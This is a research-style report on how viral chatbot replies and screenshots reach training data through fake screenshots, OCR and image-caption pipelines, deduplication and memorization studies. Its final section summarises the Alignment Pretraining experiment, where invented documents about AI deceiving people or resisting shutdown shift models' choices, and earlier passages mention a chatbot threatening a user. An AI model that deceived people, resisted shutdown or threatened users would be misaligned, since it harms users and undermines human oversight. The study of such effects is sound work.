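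Cropping can remove this context before a journalist sees the picture, and can make it unclear who wrote what. Farris and Nelson (2024), in *Categorizing Social Media Screenshots for Identifying Author Misattribution*, tested a program that tried to match each post in a screenshot with its author and time. It succeeded on about 73% of 75 screenshots. Some failures came from misread text, but pictures assembled from several posts often lacked the information the program needed. A person can use the layout of a clean screenshot to tell a user's messages from a chatbot's, but this doesn't help when the top half is missing.

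Some screenshots show posts that never existed. Farris and Nelson explain that free websites can generate a fake tweet, and that the tools built into web browsers let anyone change the words on a real page before taking a screenshot. The result looks the same as a real screenshot and has no link back to a source. *Did They Really Tweet That?* (Bradford and Nelson, 2022) describes software that searches the web for evidence that a tweet existed. Their colleagues later investigated 400 screenshots that people had shared on Twitter. They judged 272 to be real and 69 (17%) to be fake. Even these specialists could not decide about the other 59 (15%). They chose the screenshots by hand, so the 17% is not an estimate of how many are fake in general.

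Chatbot replies are harder to check than tweets because most chatbot conversations, unlike tweets, never had a public page that an archive might have saved. Repeating the prompt does not show whether a reply is genuine, because chatbots can give different answers to the same question and developers often correct notorious answers. The best evidence is usually a shared link to the conversation or the company's own records.

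One of the most widely reported screenshots of Google's AI Overviews was probably fake. It showed Google suggesting that a depressed user jump off the Golden Gate Bridge. Turner wrote that the tool "appeared to" suggest this and that Live Science could not verify the posts. On May 28, The New Daily (2024) stated as fact that users had received this advice. Two days later, Google said that many of the screenshots in circulation were fake and that the dangerous answers about depression had never appeared. Quartz then reported the bridge answer as real, although it quoted Google's denial in the same article.

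Google had an obvious interest in denying it, and outsiders can't inspect its records. But Google admitted in the same blog post that the glue and rock answers were real, which makes its denial more believable.

Text extraction would remove the fake picture from a corpus but keep these articles, and deduplication would probably keep them too. A reader may notice a wrong font or a strange layout in a fake screenshot, but those clues are lost when a journalist describes it in a sentence. The denial may be on another page, or missing from a copy that the crawler saved before May 30. Fact-checking sites do keep the false words and the correction together, since they have to repeat a fake post to refute it. Elsewhere in the corpus, the invented reply looks exactly like a paraphrase of a real one, so anyone who counts mentions of a viral output will count it too.

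## Screenshots in OCR and image-text training

A screenshot that adds no text to a text-only corpus can still reach a model that trains on images. Developers can run OCR on the screenshot and keep only the words. They can pair it with a caption from the web page or another model, or keep it in its original place among the page's paragraphs. Some also train models to predict the image itself. Chat screenshots get through some of these routes more easily than others. A model may learn to read a reply in an image without learning to write it.

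### OCR output in text corpora

If a developer runs OCR on a picture and stores only the recovered text, a model trains on that text as it would on typed text, apart from any recognition errors. Developers do this at scale with PDFs. In *Scalable Visual Pretraining for Language Intelligence*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) converted a collection of scientific PDFs into about 80 billion tokens of text and compared training on that text with training on pictures of the same pages.

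Other pipelines keep the page images next to the recovered text. *POINTS-Seeker* (2026), a paper about an AI agent that searches the web, reports filtering a public collection of Common Crawl PDFs to those in Chinese and English, then extracting their text with an OCR model. Alibaba's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) lists 3 million PDFs from Common Crawl and 4 million internal documents. It also mentions using a vision-language model (a language model that accepts images) to split books into text and figures.

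A research paper or court filing that prints a chatbot's reply as text could enter training this way. A screenshot in the same PDF would probably remain an image. Qwen3-VL's pipeline first separates text regions from other regions. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), on a scientific model from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, describes cropping images from each page and saving them as image files.

No published pipeline seems to run OCR on ordinary web images or social media screenshots and add the results to a text corpus. The nearest equivalents use such images to train models to read text in images. Qwen3-VL's developers collected 30 million real-world images, labeled the text in them with OCR models, and refined the labels with an earlier Qwen model. They don't give the source of these images, so some may be chat screenshots. *POINTS-Seeker* describes about 3 million caption and OCR samples, drawn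 mainly from a large collection of web images and a video dataset. Both datasets pair the text with its image.

Developers don't need chat screenshots for OCR training, because they can make their own pictures of text and know exactly what each one contains. According to *LongCat-Next* (2026), 75% of that model's OCR data was synthetic and the rest came from more than 90 open datasets. Laboratories that keep their training data secret may do something different.

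### Pictures with captions from the web

Image-caption datasets take most of their captions from alt text. The best-known open one, LAION-5B, has 5.85 billion pairs, according to *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of vision-language models. LAION's builders kept only the pairs that scored above a threshold on CLIP, a model that measures how well an image and a text match.

*OmniCorpus* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that captions average 27 tokens in LAION-5B and 17 in COYO-700M, a similar dataset. A full transcript of a 400-word reply would be about 20 times as long as the LAION average, so a typical caption has room for the reply's best line at most. Some dataset builders also rewrite captions. Conceptual Captions, an older set of about 3.3 million image-caption pairs, replaced specific terms with more general ones, partly to remove personal information, so a caption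 that named the chatbot and its user might lose both names.

Other filters specifically target pictures of text. If a caption repeats the words on a poster, CLIP may rate the match highly even though the caption describes nothing else in the picture. *VL-Dedup* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that T-MARS, a filter from 2023, masks the text inside each image before scoring it. Masking the text in a chat screenshot leaves only a few empty speech bubbles, so T-MARS would probably reject the image even if its alt text were a word-for-word transcript.

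### Web pages with their pictures in place

An interleaved corpus keeps a web page's images and text in their original order, so a screenshot stays with the commentary around it. *OBELICS* (2023) describes an early open corpus of this kind, built by Laurençon, Saulnier and colleagues at Hugging Face. *MINT-1T* (2024) and OmniCorpus are later and much larger.

| Corpus | Documents | Images | Text tokens | How it recognizes repeated images |
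|---|---|---|---|---|
| OBELICS | 141 million | 353 million | 115 billion | Same web address |
| MINT-1T | 1.05 billion | 3.4 billion | 1.02 trillion | Identical file, within one snapshot |
| OmniCorpus | 2.2 billion | 8.6 billion | 1.7 trillion | Similar appearance |

OBELICS uses snapshots from February 2020 to early 2023, so it covers only the first few months of widespread chatbot use. MINT-1T ends in April 2024, a month before Google's AI Overviews recommended putting glue on pizza. OmniCorpus also includes Chinese websites and frames from YouTube videos, which together account for more than half of its images.

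Laurençon and colleagues looked through 250 OBELICS documents by hand. They found that 30% had at least one image containing a written word, and 5% had images of structured text, such as slides, tables or scanned documents. Chat screenshots would presumably count as structured text. Five percent of the 141 million documents in OBELICS is about 7 million, though a sample of 250 gives only a rough estimate. News sites are the most common source of OBELICS documents, which makes chat screenshots more likely to appear in the dataset, since news articles often show the screenshot they discuss.

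A page's images are used only if its text passes certain filters. OBELICS drops paragraphs of fewer than four words and documents of fewer than ten, so a post that says only "look at this" is removed along with its screenshot. The image must also still be online when the dataset's builders try to download it, because Common Crawl's archive gave them only its address. The OBELICS builders were able to download images from 55% of 3.6 billion links.

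#### The shape of a phone screenshot

All three corpora drop images with a side shorter than 150 pixels, but normal screenshots are larger than that. OBELICS and OmniCorpus also drop images with one side more than twice as long as the other, mainly to remove banners and other junk. *WAON* (2025), which presents 155 million Japanese image-caption pairs, applies the same limits. The limit on shape excludes full-screen screenshots from many recent phones, whose screens are slightly too tall.

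| Picture of a chat | Width × height in pixels | Height ÷ width | Within 0.5 to 2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole screen of a recent phone | 1170 × 2532 | 2.16 | No |
| The same, with 200 pixels cropped off | 1170 × 2332 | 1.99 | Yes |
| Whole screen of an older phone | 1080 × 1920 | 1.78 | Yes |
| Two recent phone screens side by side | 2340 × 2532 | 1.08 | Yes |
| One short reply cut out as a strip | 1170 × 450 | 0.38 | No |
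| Long conversation captured by scrolling | 1170 × 6000 | 5.13 | No |
| Browser window on a laptop | 1440 × 900 | 0.63 | Yes |

Cropping as little as 8% off a tall screenshot makes it acceptable, and people often trim the status bar and keyboard anyway. A strip with only the punchline fails badly, as does a long scroll with the whole conversation.

*MINT-1T* gives only an upper limit on aspect ratio, which is 2 for images from web pages. If the ratio is the longer side divided by the shorter one, the results match the table. If it is width divided by height, every tall screenshot passes, including the long scrolling one. The limit for PDFs is 3, so a full phone screenshot in a PDF would pass under either definition.

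OmniCorpus also removes images that pass the shape rule but score below 3.7 on a program that predicts how attractive people will find a picture, and a gray chat window may score poorly. NVIDIA's data-preparation software has filters for blurred images, QR codes, and images that match their text poorly, according to NVIDIA's *Interleaved Filters*. It can also remove samples with an unusual ratio of images to text, which might affect a thread where people post one screenshot after another, but this filter removes nothing by default.

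The pipeline in *Intern-S2-Preview* measures how much better a language model predicts a page's text when it is also given the page's images, and keeps pages where the improvement is large. An article that quotes a reply shown in its own screenshot would score well, because the model could read the quotation in the image. T-MARS, by contrast, penalizes this kind of repetition. But the input to the *Intern-S2-Preview* pipeline is limited to scientific PDFs, so it is unlikely to include such an article.

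### When two pictures count as the same

OBELICS, MINT-1T and OmniCorpus remove every copy of an image that appears more than ten times. Text deduplication usually keeps one copy, but this rule is meant to remove icons and advertisements. A screenshot with ten copies can therefore be removed entirely if an eleventh appears.

How quickly a viral screenshot reaches this limit depends on how the corpus recognizes copies. If a screenshot is on 200 pages that pass the other filters, and every page embeds the same file from the same address, OBELICS removes it from all of them. If each site uploads its own file, OBELICS counts 200 different images and keeps them all. MINT-1T compares exact hashes of the image files, and websites commonly recompress uploads, so most of the copies would probably stay unless more than ten pages in a snapshot had exactly the same file. OmniCorpus compares appearance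 and would probably remove all 200. This rule wouldn't remove a screenshot on only eight pages from any of the three corpora, so that screenshot would get more exposure in OmniCorpus than the one on 200 pages.

OBELICS also groups documents with identical sets of images and keeps only the most recent document in each group. If eight blog posts embed the same screenshot from the same address as their only image, the rule removes seven of them, even if their commentary differs. This could easily happen, since the median OBELICS document has one image. The rule is odd, because the builders avoid strict image deduplication on the grounds that different pages provide different context for the same image.

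#### Perceptual hashes

OmniCorpus finds similar images with perceptual hashes, short codes that change little when an image changes little. A common version shrinks the picture to 32 × 32 gray pixels and calculates the strength of 64 broad patterns of light and dark. It records a 1 for each pattern stronger than the median and a 0 for each weaker one. Another version shrinks the picture further and records whether each pixel is brighter than its neighbor. Two pictures count as copies if their codes differ in at most a few bits.

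Recompressing an image mainly affects fine detail, so its perceptual hash hardly changes. Cropping shifts what remains of the image and can change many bits of the hash. Liu and colleagues note that perceptual hashes can find near-identical copies, but finding cropped, rotated or recolored ones takes other methods.

Dark mode is the extreme case. If it reversed the brightness of every pixel, each broad pattern would change sign, as would the median, so nearly every bit of the hash would flip. Real dark modes don't reverse brightness exactly, and colored speech bubbles may stay the same, but the hashes should still be far apart. Screenshots of the same conversation in light and dark mode would therefore count as different pictures.

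Chat screenshots can also cause false matches. When a screenshot 2,532 pixels tall is shrunk to 32 rows, each row covers about 79 pixels of the original, typically more than a line of text. The hash then records the position of the speech bubbles but little of the text. Two replies of similar length in the same app could therefore get nearly identical hashes. Corpus builders might remove a dozen different replies as copies of one overused image, depending on how strictly they compare the hashes.

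#### Embeddings for finding copies

Neural networks can find more heavily edited copies by computing an embedding of each image. *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026), which describes an image generator, reports using embeddings designed for copy detection and a detector for AI-generated images to reduce about 5 billion images to 3 billion. The detector looks for AI-made pictures, so a screenshot of AI-written text shouldn't trigger it.

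Editing can still defeat these methods. Liu and colleagues tested image matching on photographs and product pictures and measured it by F1, a score that accounts for both missed and false matches and has a maximum of 1. A classifier that used only image features scored 0.9997 on the original pictures and 0 on the most heavily edited ones. The test included no chat screenshots, but it shows that results on clean images can greatly overstate how well a method handles edited ones.

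They also found that a few wrong matches could group many unrelated pictures together. One classifier made no false matches among the labeled test pairs, but chains of matches elsewhere joined more than 7.7 million pairs that showed different things. Limiting the size of each group reduced these to 385. Even when nearly all the groups were correct, keeping only one picture and its caption from each group lost information. In a sample of 50 groups, between 70 and 141 of 187 deletions removed a fact that no remaining caption contained, depending on how strictly two AI auditors counted. The captions for a viral screenshot probably vary at least as much, since one writer might name the chatbot, another might give the prompt and a third might explain that it was a joke.

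### Captions that models write

Developers increasingly replace web captions with longer ones written by a vision-language model. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* describes training a 32-billion-parameter model for this task. The model takes an image and any accompanying text, and describes the objects, layout and context. In principle, it could transcribe a chat screenshot that nobody on the web had typed out, which would add the chatbot's reply to the training data as text.

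The report doesn't describe how the captioning model handles pictures that are mostly text. It might write "a screenshot of a conversation with an AI assistant", summarize the reply, or copy it out. The choice affects which screenshots are removed as duplicates, because Qwen3-VL's pipeline deduplicates image-caption pairs by comparing only the meaning of the new captions. If the captions transcribe the text, the light and dark versions of a screenshot match and the pipeline removes one. Generic captions can make screenshots of entirely different replies match, so the pipeline could remove most of them.

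New captions can also make the training data worse. If the original alt text was a full transcript, the new caption might leave the words out. When the text in the screenshot is small or blurred, the captioning model may get words wrong, creating another misquotation for later models to learn from.

Image generators use captions in the opposite direction, learning to produce a picture from its description. *Ovis-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes a generator designed to draw legible text. Its developers rewrote captions in Chinese and English and deliberately included posters, banners and interface layouts in the training data. Chat screenshots would suit that purpose well, but a generator could learn to draw a convincing chat window without learning what any real chatbot said.

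### Reading a reply or learning it

Whether a model can later write a reply from a screenshot depends largely on what it has to predict during training. In *More Than Seeing* (2026), models train on text and images together from the start. Software turns each image into a series of numerical patches and places them between the text tokens. It then calculates the loss, the error that training reduces, at the text tokens only:

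L = −Σ log p(xₜ | everything before position t), summed over text positions

*What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (2026), a study of smaller models, uses the same rule. The model takes the words in a screenshot as input but never has to predict them. Suppose a page shows a screenshot of a threat, followed by the sentence "I only asked about the weather." Training teaches the model to predict that sentence, and the model learns from the threat only to the extent that it helps with that prediction.

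A page may also contain a transcript of the screenshot. If the transcript comes before the picture, the model has to predict it from text alone, as in a text-only corpus, but if it comes after, the model can copy the words from the picture. For each token, the training signal on the score of the correct token is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. Suppose the model would give a word in an unfamiliar reply a probability of 0.1 without the picture, and 0.99 if it can read the word in the picture. Seeing the picture first then reduces the signal from 0.9 to 0.01, making it 90 times weaker, so a model that reads well is trained only weakly to memorize what it reads.

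Developers usually put the image before the text when they train models to read. In Qwen3-VL's data for long documents, several page images come before the text recovered from them, and *POINTS-Seeker* also describes placing images first. A caption that transcribes a screenshot has the same weakness if the model sees the screenshot before predicting the caption. *NeoMME* (2026), on a model that turns text and images into embeddings, describes hiding parts of the input in a way that discourages the model from relying on text alone.

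*POINTS-Seeker* and the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* both describe a first training stage that trains only the small component connecting the image processor to the language model. The language model's own parameters stay fixed, so it can't learn any facts from the captions and OCR text in this stage. Qwen3-VL's later stages train all the parameters.

The text must also be legible. To test their dataset, the MINT-1T researchers trained models that process images at a resolution of 378 pixels and represent each image with 128 tokens. Shrinking a phone screenshot from 2,532 pixels tall to 378 reduces 50-pixel letters to less than 8 pixels. From a screenshot of a long reply, those models probably learned little more than that it showed a chat window. Qwen3-VL processes images at their original resolution and could read the reply.

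Some mixtures contain a substantial amount of image data. *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026) combines 250 billion text tokens with 75 billion tokens from captioned web images and interleaved pages. In *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?*, images for OCR make up 28% of the image-text tokens. But each image in that study comes with an average of 86 text tokens, far fewer than the average reply in the SHARECHAT collection has.

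### Predicting the page image itself

A model can also learn to predict images. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a first stage in which an open model learns to predict text, images and audio, all represented as tokens from a fixed set. In the second stage, it predicts only text. A screenshot in the first stage would itself be a prediction target, even without a caption. Whether the model could learn the screenshot's wording depends on whether the image tokens preserve small letters.

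Zhang and colleagues provide the best evidence on whether a model can learn anything from images of text that it can use without images. They further trained existing models on ordinary text plus a collection of scientific PDFs. One version of each model received the PDFs as text extracted by OCR and page-parsing software, while the other received the same pages as images. Both versions were then fine-tuned identically to answer questions in the expected format.

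For the image version, a fixed vision network turned each page into a sequence of patches, each represented by a list of numbers. The researchers removed blank areas and trained the language model to predict the next patch from the previous ones. It didn't have to reproduce the patch. It only had to pick it out from other patches in the same batch:

L = −(1/n) Σᵢ log [ exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) ]

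Here sᵢⱼ is the cosine similarity between the model's prediction i and the actual patch j, sᵢᵢ is the prediction's similarity to the correct patch, and the constant τ controls how sharply the loss separates the correct patch from the others.

They tested the models on questions in plain text. The table gives their scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

| Starting model | No PDFs | PDFs as text | PDFs as images |
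|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 | 77.8 | 76.2 | 79.3 |
| Qwen 3 | 75.1 | 74.9 | 77.1 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 27.5 | 30.2 | 33.1 |
| Llama 3.1 | 39.7 | 43.9 | 47.1 |

The image versions also outperformed the text versions on the three other text tests for all four starting models, though often by less than a point. They used about 20 billion tokens for the PDFs, compared with 80 billion for the text versions. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so a three-point difference is only about six questions, but luck is a less likely explanation for a consistent advantage across models and tests.

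This suggests that training on page images can improve what a model writes when it sees only text. It is weaker evidence about chat screenshots, because Zhang and colleagues attribute the advantage to figures, equations, tables and layout, which text extraction damages. When they sorted the test material by visual structure, the two versions did equally well on pages that were mostly text. A screenshot of a chatbot's reply is nearly all text, so there is little reason to expect it to work better than a transcript.

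Equal performance doesn't show that a thousand screenshots of a passage would affect a model as much as a thousand typed copies. The study measured reasoning and general knowledge, not whether a model could repeat a particular passage, and picking out the next patch may not require knowing the exact words on it. All the models had also learned language from text beforehand, and the study leaves open whether the method would work on pictures other than scientific pages.

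*Intern-S2-Preview*, from the same laboratory, reports using the method in continued pretraining of a 397-billion-parameter model, again on scientific documents. The method does not require scientific documents, however, and because it needs neither captions nor OCR, a developer could apply it to a large collection of screenshots with little extra effort.

To test the effect of screenshots directly, researchers could invent several hundred chatbot replies, train one model on screenshots of them and another on the same replies as text, and then ask both models about the replies without showing a picture. If the model trained on screenshots could describe the replies but not quote them, screenshots would affect models more like paraphrases than like full reposts.

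## What models learn from exact, altered and paraphrased copies

Copies of a chatbot's reply could teach a model the reply's wording, facts about it, or a tendency to behave as that chatbot did. A model that has learned the facts without the wording can describe the reply but not quote it. Suppose a chatbot threatens to report a user to the police, and thousands of pages cover the story. A later model might complete the threat word for word when someone types its first half. It might correctly answer a question about what the chatbot threatened to do, or it might start making threats itself.

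Researchers use different experiments to test whether a model has learned a text's wording, its facts or the behavior it describes, and a result for one is not evidence for the others. A model can reproduce a sentence and still answer a simple question about it incorrectly. Training can also teach a model that a chatbot once made a threat without making the model any more likely to produce one.

### Altered copies and the original wording

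The clearest measurements of altered copies come from research on copyright traps, unique passages that writers could hide in their work to check whether a model had trained on it. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) used a language model to write 100 passages of 100 tokens each. They put ten copies of each passage into its own public-domain book, then trained an existing 1.3-billion-parameter model once on all 100 books. One copy was always the original, and in the other nine they replaced a set number of randomly chosen tokens, usually with words that would plausibly fit.

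They then measured how well the model predicted each original passage, compared with a second model that had not trained on the books. They did the same for 100 similar passages left out of the books. The detection score is the probability that a randomly chosen planted passage scores higher on this measure than one they left out. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1.

| Copies in the book | Detection score |
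|---|---|
| Ten exact copies | 0.90 |
| The original and nine copies with 4 tokens changed | 0.87 |
| The original and nine copies with 32 tokens changed | 0.68 |
| The original alone | 0.59 |

Nine extra exact copies raise the score by 0.31. Nine copies with 4 changed tokens raise it by 0.28, about 90% as much as exact copies, and nine with 32 changed tokens raise it by 0.09, or 29% as much as exact copies.

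These percentages are rough because the score doesn't rise evenly with each copy. *The mosaic memory of large language models* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2026), a later version of the study published in *Nature Communications*, solved this by also training models on different numbers of exact copies. The researchers could then find how many exact copies would give the same score as a set of altered ones, and divide to get the value of one altered copy. Across four small models, a copy with a tenth of its tokens replaced was worth 0.60 to 0.65 of an exact copy, and one with half replaced was worth 0.13 to 0.19. The abstract gives 0.8 as the maximum for an altered copy. For one of the models, GPT-Neo 1.3B, the paper also reports results for other kinds of change.

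| Change to the 100-token passage | Value compared with an exact copy |
|---|---|
| 1 random token inserted between 20-token pieces | 0.83 |
| 10 random tokens inserted between 20-token pieces | 0.70 |
| 10 tokens replaced with plausible ones | 0.65 |
| 10 tokens replaced with random ones | 0.54 |
| 20-token pieces scattered across the training data | 0.48 |
| 20 tokens replaced with random ones | 0.34 |
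| Paraphrase by GPT-4o | 0.34 |
| Paraphrase by Mistral 7B | 0.21 |
| Paraphrase by Llama 3 8B | 0.13 |

The retyped transcript with one wrong word in twenty would therefore probably be worth more than 0.65 of an exact copy, although MinHash often misses it. A quotation that substring deduplication misses because a journalist inserted "the chatbot wrote" resembles the passages with inserted tokens, so a model would probably still learn most of what it would from an unbroken quotation.

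Shared words mattered much more than shared meaning. Replacing 10 tokens with plausible words instead of random ones raised the value by only 0.11, and replacing 5 more tokens canceled this gain. GPT-4o's paraphrases had the highest value, but they also kept the most original wording, on average 73 of 100 tokens, compared with 37 for Llama's. A headline such as "Chatbot threatens user" keeps almost none of the chatbot's wording, so its value for learning the exact words is presumably well below 0.13. Shilov and colleagues caution that larger models, or models trained from scratch, might depend more on meaning.

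Copies with a few changed words can contribute nearly as much as exact copies, but the paraphrases contributed about a third as much at most. In the university's news article, *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards*, Ntumba (2026) overstates the paraphrases' contribution by writing that "modified or reworded" text can contribute nearly as much as exact copies.

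To measure how common altered copies are, the researchers searched SlimPajama, whose builders had already removed near-duplicate documents. They picked 100 passages that each occurred about 1,000 times and looked for altered versions in 5% of the corpus. Scaling the counts up to the whole corpus gives the average passage about 4,000 additional versions within 14 edits and more than 20,000 within 50. Removing every version that shared 50 consecutive tokens with the original would still leave about 2,500 at a distance of 20 edits. But this step did remove many of the closest copies, so the abstract goes too far in describing altered copies as "untouched" by deduplication.

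These passages are also unlike viral replies. One example comes from Wikipedia articles about French communes, which repeat a template with a new name and a few new details. The search shows that many altered copies survive deduplication, but it can't show how many altered copies of a popular transcript would.

### Copy counts and the size of the corpus

Shilov and colleagues added their passages to models that other developers had already trained. For *HUBBLE*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) instead trained models with 1 billion or 8 billion parameters from scratch, on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of filtered web text. They planted book passages, invented biographies, chats and test questions, and randomly assigned each text to appear between 0 and 256 times. They also removed existing copies from the web text, so they knew exactly how many times each text appeared.

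The next table gives detection scores for the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens, based on how well it predicts each text.

| Copies in training | Passages from little-read books | Invented biographies | Test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| 16 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 64 | 0.996 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 256 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

A single copy left almost no detectable trace, while 64 copies made detection nearly perfect. With the same number of copies, the model trained on 500 billion tokens memorized the planted texts less well on nearly every test than the one trained on 100 billion. Wei and colleagues conclude that memorization depends on how frequent a text is relative to the size of the corpus.

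FineWeb has 30 times as many tokens as the larger Hubble corpus. If memorization depended only on a passage's share of the corpus, a passage would need about 1,900 copies in FineWeb to match 64 in Hubble. That number is probably too high for a leading model, because Hubble's 8-billion-parameter models memorized texts after fewer repetitions than the smaller ones did, and leading models are larger still. Even so, TxT360's schedule repeats popular pages at most ten times, which may be too few for a model to memorize a transcript from one surviving repost. A model is much more likely to memorize a line quoted in a thousand articles.

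The timing of the copies also matters. In six further models with 1 billion parameters, the researchers planted the texts only during part of training. By the end of training, the models had forgotten texts that appeared only in the first quarter, but they remembered texts from the last quarter better than if the same copies had been spread over the whole run. A news article about a chatbot could therefore have more influence if a developer includes it in the carefully selected text that often comes at the end of training.

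A model can retain a detectable trace of a passage without being able to recite it. The 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens predicted Wikipedia passages with four copies in its training data measurably better than passages it had not trained on. But a stricter test of whether it could continue a passage exactly showed a difference only at 16 copies or more. Shilov and colleagues also tested whether their models could approximately reproduce the planted passages, and altered copies helped with this about as much as they helped with detection.

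Wei and colleagues expected models to memorize passages from popular books better than passages from less popular ones, since the rest of the corpus presumably discusses popular books more. The smaller models showed no noticeable difference, and the larger ones showed only a slight one. If the same holds for viral outputs, commentary that doesn't quote a reply will do little to help a model recite it.

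### Learning that a chatbot said something

Commentary on a viral output can still teach a model that the chatbot said it. Much of this research builds on an experiment by Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) in *Physics of Language Models*. They invented 100,000 people, each with a birthday, a birth city, a university, a subject of study, an employer and a place of work. They trained small models from scratch on six-sentence biographies of these people, then trained them further on questions and answers about half of the people and tested them with questions about the other half.

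When each person had one biography, the models memorized the text almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the questions correctly. Most of the correct answers were birthdays, which always came right after the name. Training larger models for up to 1,350 passes did not fix the problem. With five biographies per person that differed in wording and sentence order, accuracy rose to 96.6%. Accuracy was 41% when only the wording changed and 70% when the same six sentences appeared in five different orders.

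The researchers explain this by examining the models' internal representations. In a model trained on one biography per person, a simple classifier could almost never predict a person's employer from the model's state just after the name. It succeeded only at the word right before the employer. The model had in effect learned that someone with a particular birthday and university works at Meta, so the name alone was not enough to retrieve the employer. In a model trained on varied biographies of each person, the classifier could predict nearly all the facts as soon as the name appeared.

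Identical reposts of a transcript may have the same weakness. A model could learn that a particular threat follows a particular user message without connecting the threat to the chatbot's name, which many transcripts don't include. News stories put the name, the threat and the company in many orders, much like the varied biographies.

Other text in the corpus can partly make up for a lack of variety. When Allen-Zhu and Li wrote varied biographies for only some of the people, the models also answered more questions correctly about everyone else. In another experiment, they mixed questions and answers about half of the people into the original training, and accuracy on the other half reached 86.6% with one biography each. Varied articles about other chatbots, or question-and-answer pages, could therefore help a model answer questions about a viral reply that survives only as identical copies.

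Wei and colleagues tested the effect of paraphrases within ordinary web text. After training on 100 billion tokens that included sixteen exact copies of an invented biography, their 8-billion-parameter model could almost always supply a missing detail if the prompt contained the rest of the biography. Accuracy fell considerably when the prompt gave only the person's name. At high copy counts, training on paraphrased biographies led to better accuracy on these name-only questions than training on exact copies.

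Later studies suggest that paraphrasing helps less than other kinds of variety. In *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026) used 36 recent research papers, court opinions and medical case reports that their models had not trained on. They compared repeating each document, adding nine paraphrases, and adding new text in which a language model explained the content as a blog post, a textbook chapter, and a question with an answer. Every version had the same total number of tokens about the documents. One experiment continued training a 7-billion-parameter model under conditions close to its original pretraining.

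| Text added to training | Correct on stated facts | Correct on inferences from the facts | Log-probability of the original phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3% | 41.3% | −16.3 |
| The document, repeated | 37.2% | 42.1% | −10.0 |
| The document and nine paraphrases | 37.5% | 41.7% | −10.3 |
| The document, paraphrases and explanations | 40.3% | 49.2% | −9.6 |
| Explanations only | 42.3% | 50.9% | −12.0 |

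In the last column, a number closer to zero means that the model assigns a higher probability to the document's own phrases. The model trained only on explanations did best on the questions, but it was the worst of the four trained on the material at predicting the original phrases. It may have learned more of the documents' content and less of their wording. The explanations contained those phrases less often than the documents and paraphrases did, so the better answers didn't come from seeing the phrases more often.

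In this study, paraphrases alone worked only slightly better than repetition. The researchers report that paraphrasing helps only when the model updates its parameters after small batches of text, which may explain why earlier studies disagreed. Developers normally use large batches for pretraining. A model with 1 billion parameters gained little from explanations, while larger models gained more.

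This suggests that fifty rewrites of one agency report on a viral chatbot reply may teach a model little more than fifty copies would. An interview, an analysis and a forum discussion that explain the reply should teach it more, provided they state what the chatbot said. However, the gains in the table are modest. Explanations may also matter less for a simple fact, since a threat is much easier to understand than a research paper.

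*Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) provides similar evidence for short facts. Its models, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, trained either on repeated statements of a fact or on a mix of restatements, questions and implications. After repetition, the models' accuracy was 26 to 28 percentage points higher under lenient marking than under strict marking, so their answers were often only roughly right. After the varied examples, the gap was 3 to 4 points. A model trained mostly on copies of one transcript might likewise recall that a chatbot threatened someone but get the details wrong.

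In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026), however, models needed examples of how people ask for facts, and additional statements did not replace those examples. The models trained on 300 facts only as statements, then had to supply them in two request formats that the training text never used. With statements alone, they succeeded 0% and 2.4% of the time. When the researchers wrote 5% of the target facts, all outside the 300, in other request formats, success rose to 38.1% and 71.8%. Using declarative paraphrases for that 5% instead gave only 0.3% and 6.2%.

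This doesn't contradict Allen-Zhu and Li, whose models were trained on questions about half of the people before the test. Web text is full of questions, and developers later train chatbots on many more, so when a model can't recall a viral reply, a lack of training on questions probably isn't the reason.

### Text about AI and how models behave

A model that learns chatbots have threatened people might become more likely to do so itself, if it treats such stories as evidence of how an AI behaves. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) is the best direct test of this. It trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models on about 550 billion tokens each, changing only the text about AI.

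The first model trained on ordinary web text. The second trained on the same text after the researchers removed documents that matched a blocklist of AI terms. These documents made up 9.3% of the main training data. The third trained on the ordinary text plus about 5.5 billion tokens of invented documents in which AI systems behave in misaligned ways, such as deceiving people or resisting shutdown. The fourth trained on the ordinary text plus the same amount of invented text in which AI systems face similar situations and behave well. The invented documents included news articles, research papers, lectures and science fiction.

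The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant, described a situation, and asked it to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action. They had written documents about 2,671 of the situations and none about the other 1,503. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

| Training text | Situations that the added documents cover | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
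| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Extra documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

Extra stories of bad behavior had a small effect that did not extend to new situations. Guessing between two options would give 50%, so the third model had roughly no preference between good and bad actions. The stories of good behavior had a far larger effect, which did extend to new situations. Ordinary web text already contains many stories about dangerous AI, which may be why adding more made little difference.

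Each situation had an average of 2,780 misaligned documents, or about 2 million tokens, as much text as nearly 2,000 news articles of 800 words. Together with thousands of documents about each of the other situations, they raised the rate of misaligned choices by 6 points. As a rough comparison, coverage of one viral reply would make up a much smaller share of a 15-trillion-token corpus than these documents did of their training data, so its effect on behavior is probably too small to measure. Writing about AI as a whole could still matter, as the results from the model trained without it suggest. But the blocklist removed everything from science fiction to safety research, so we can't tell from the experiment how much of the difference came from viral replies.

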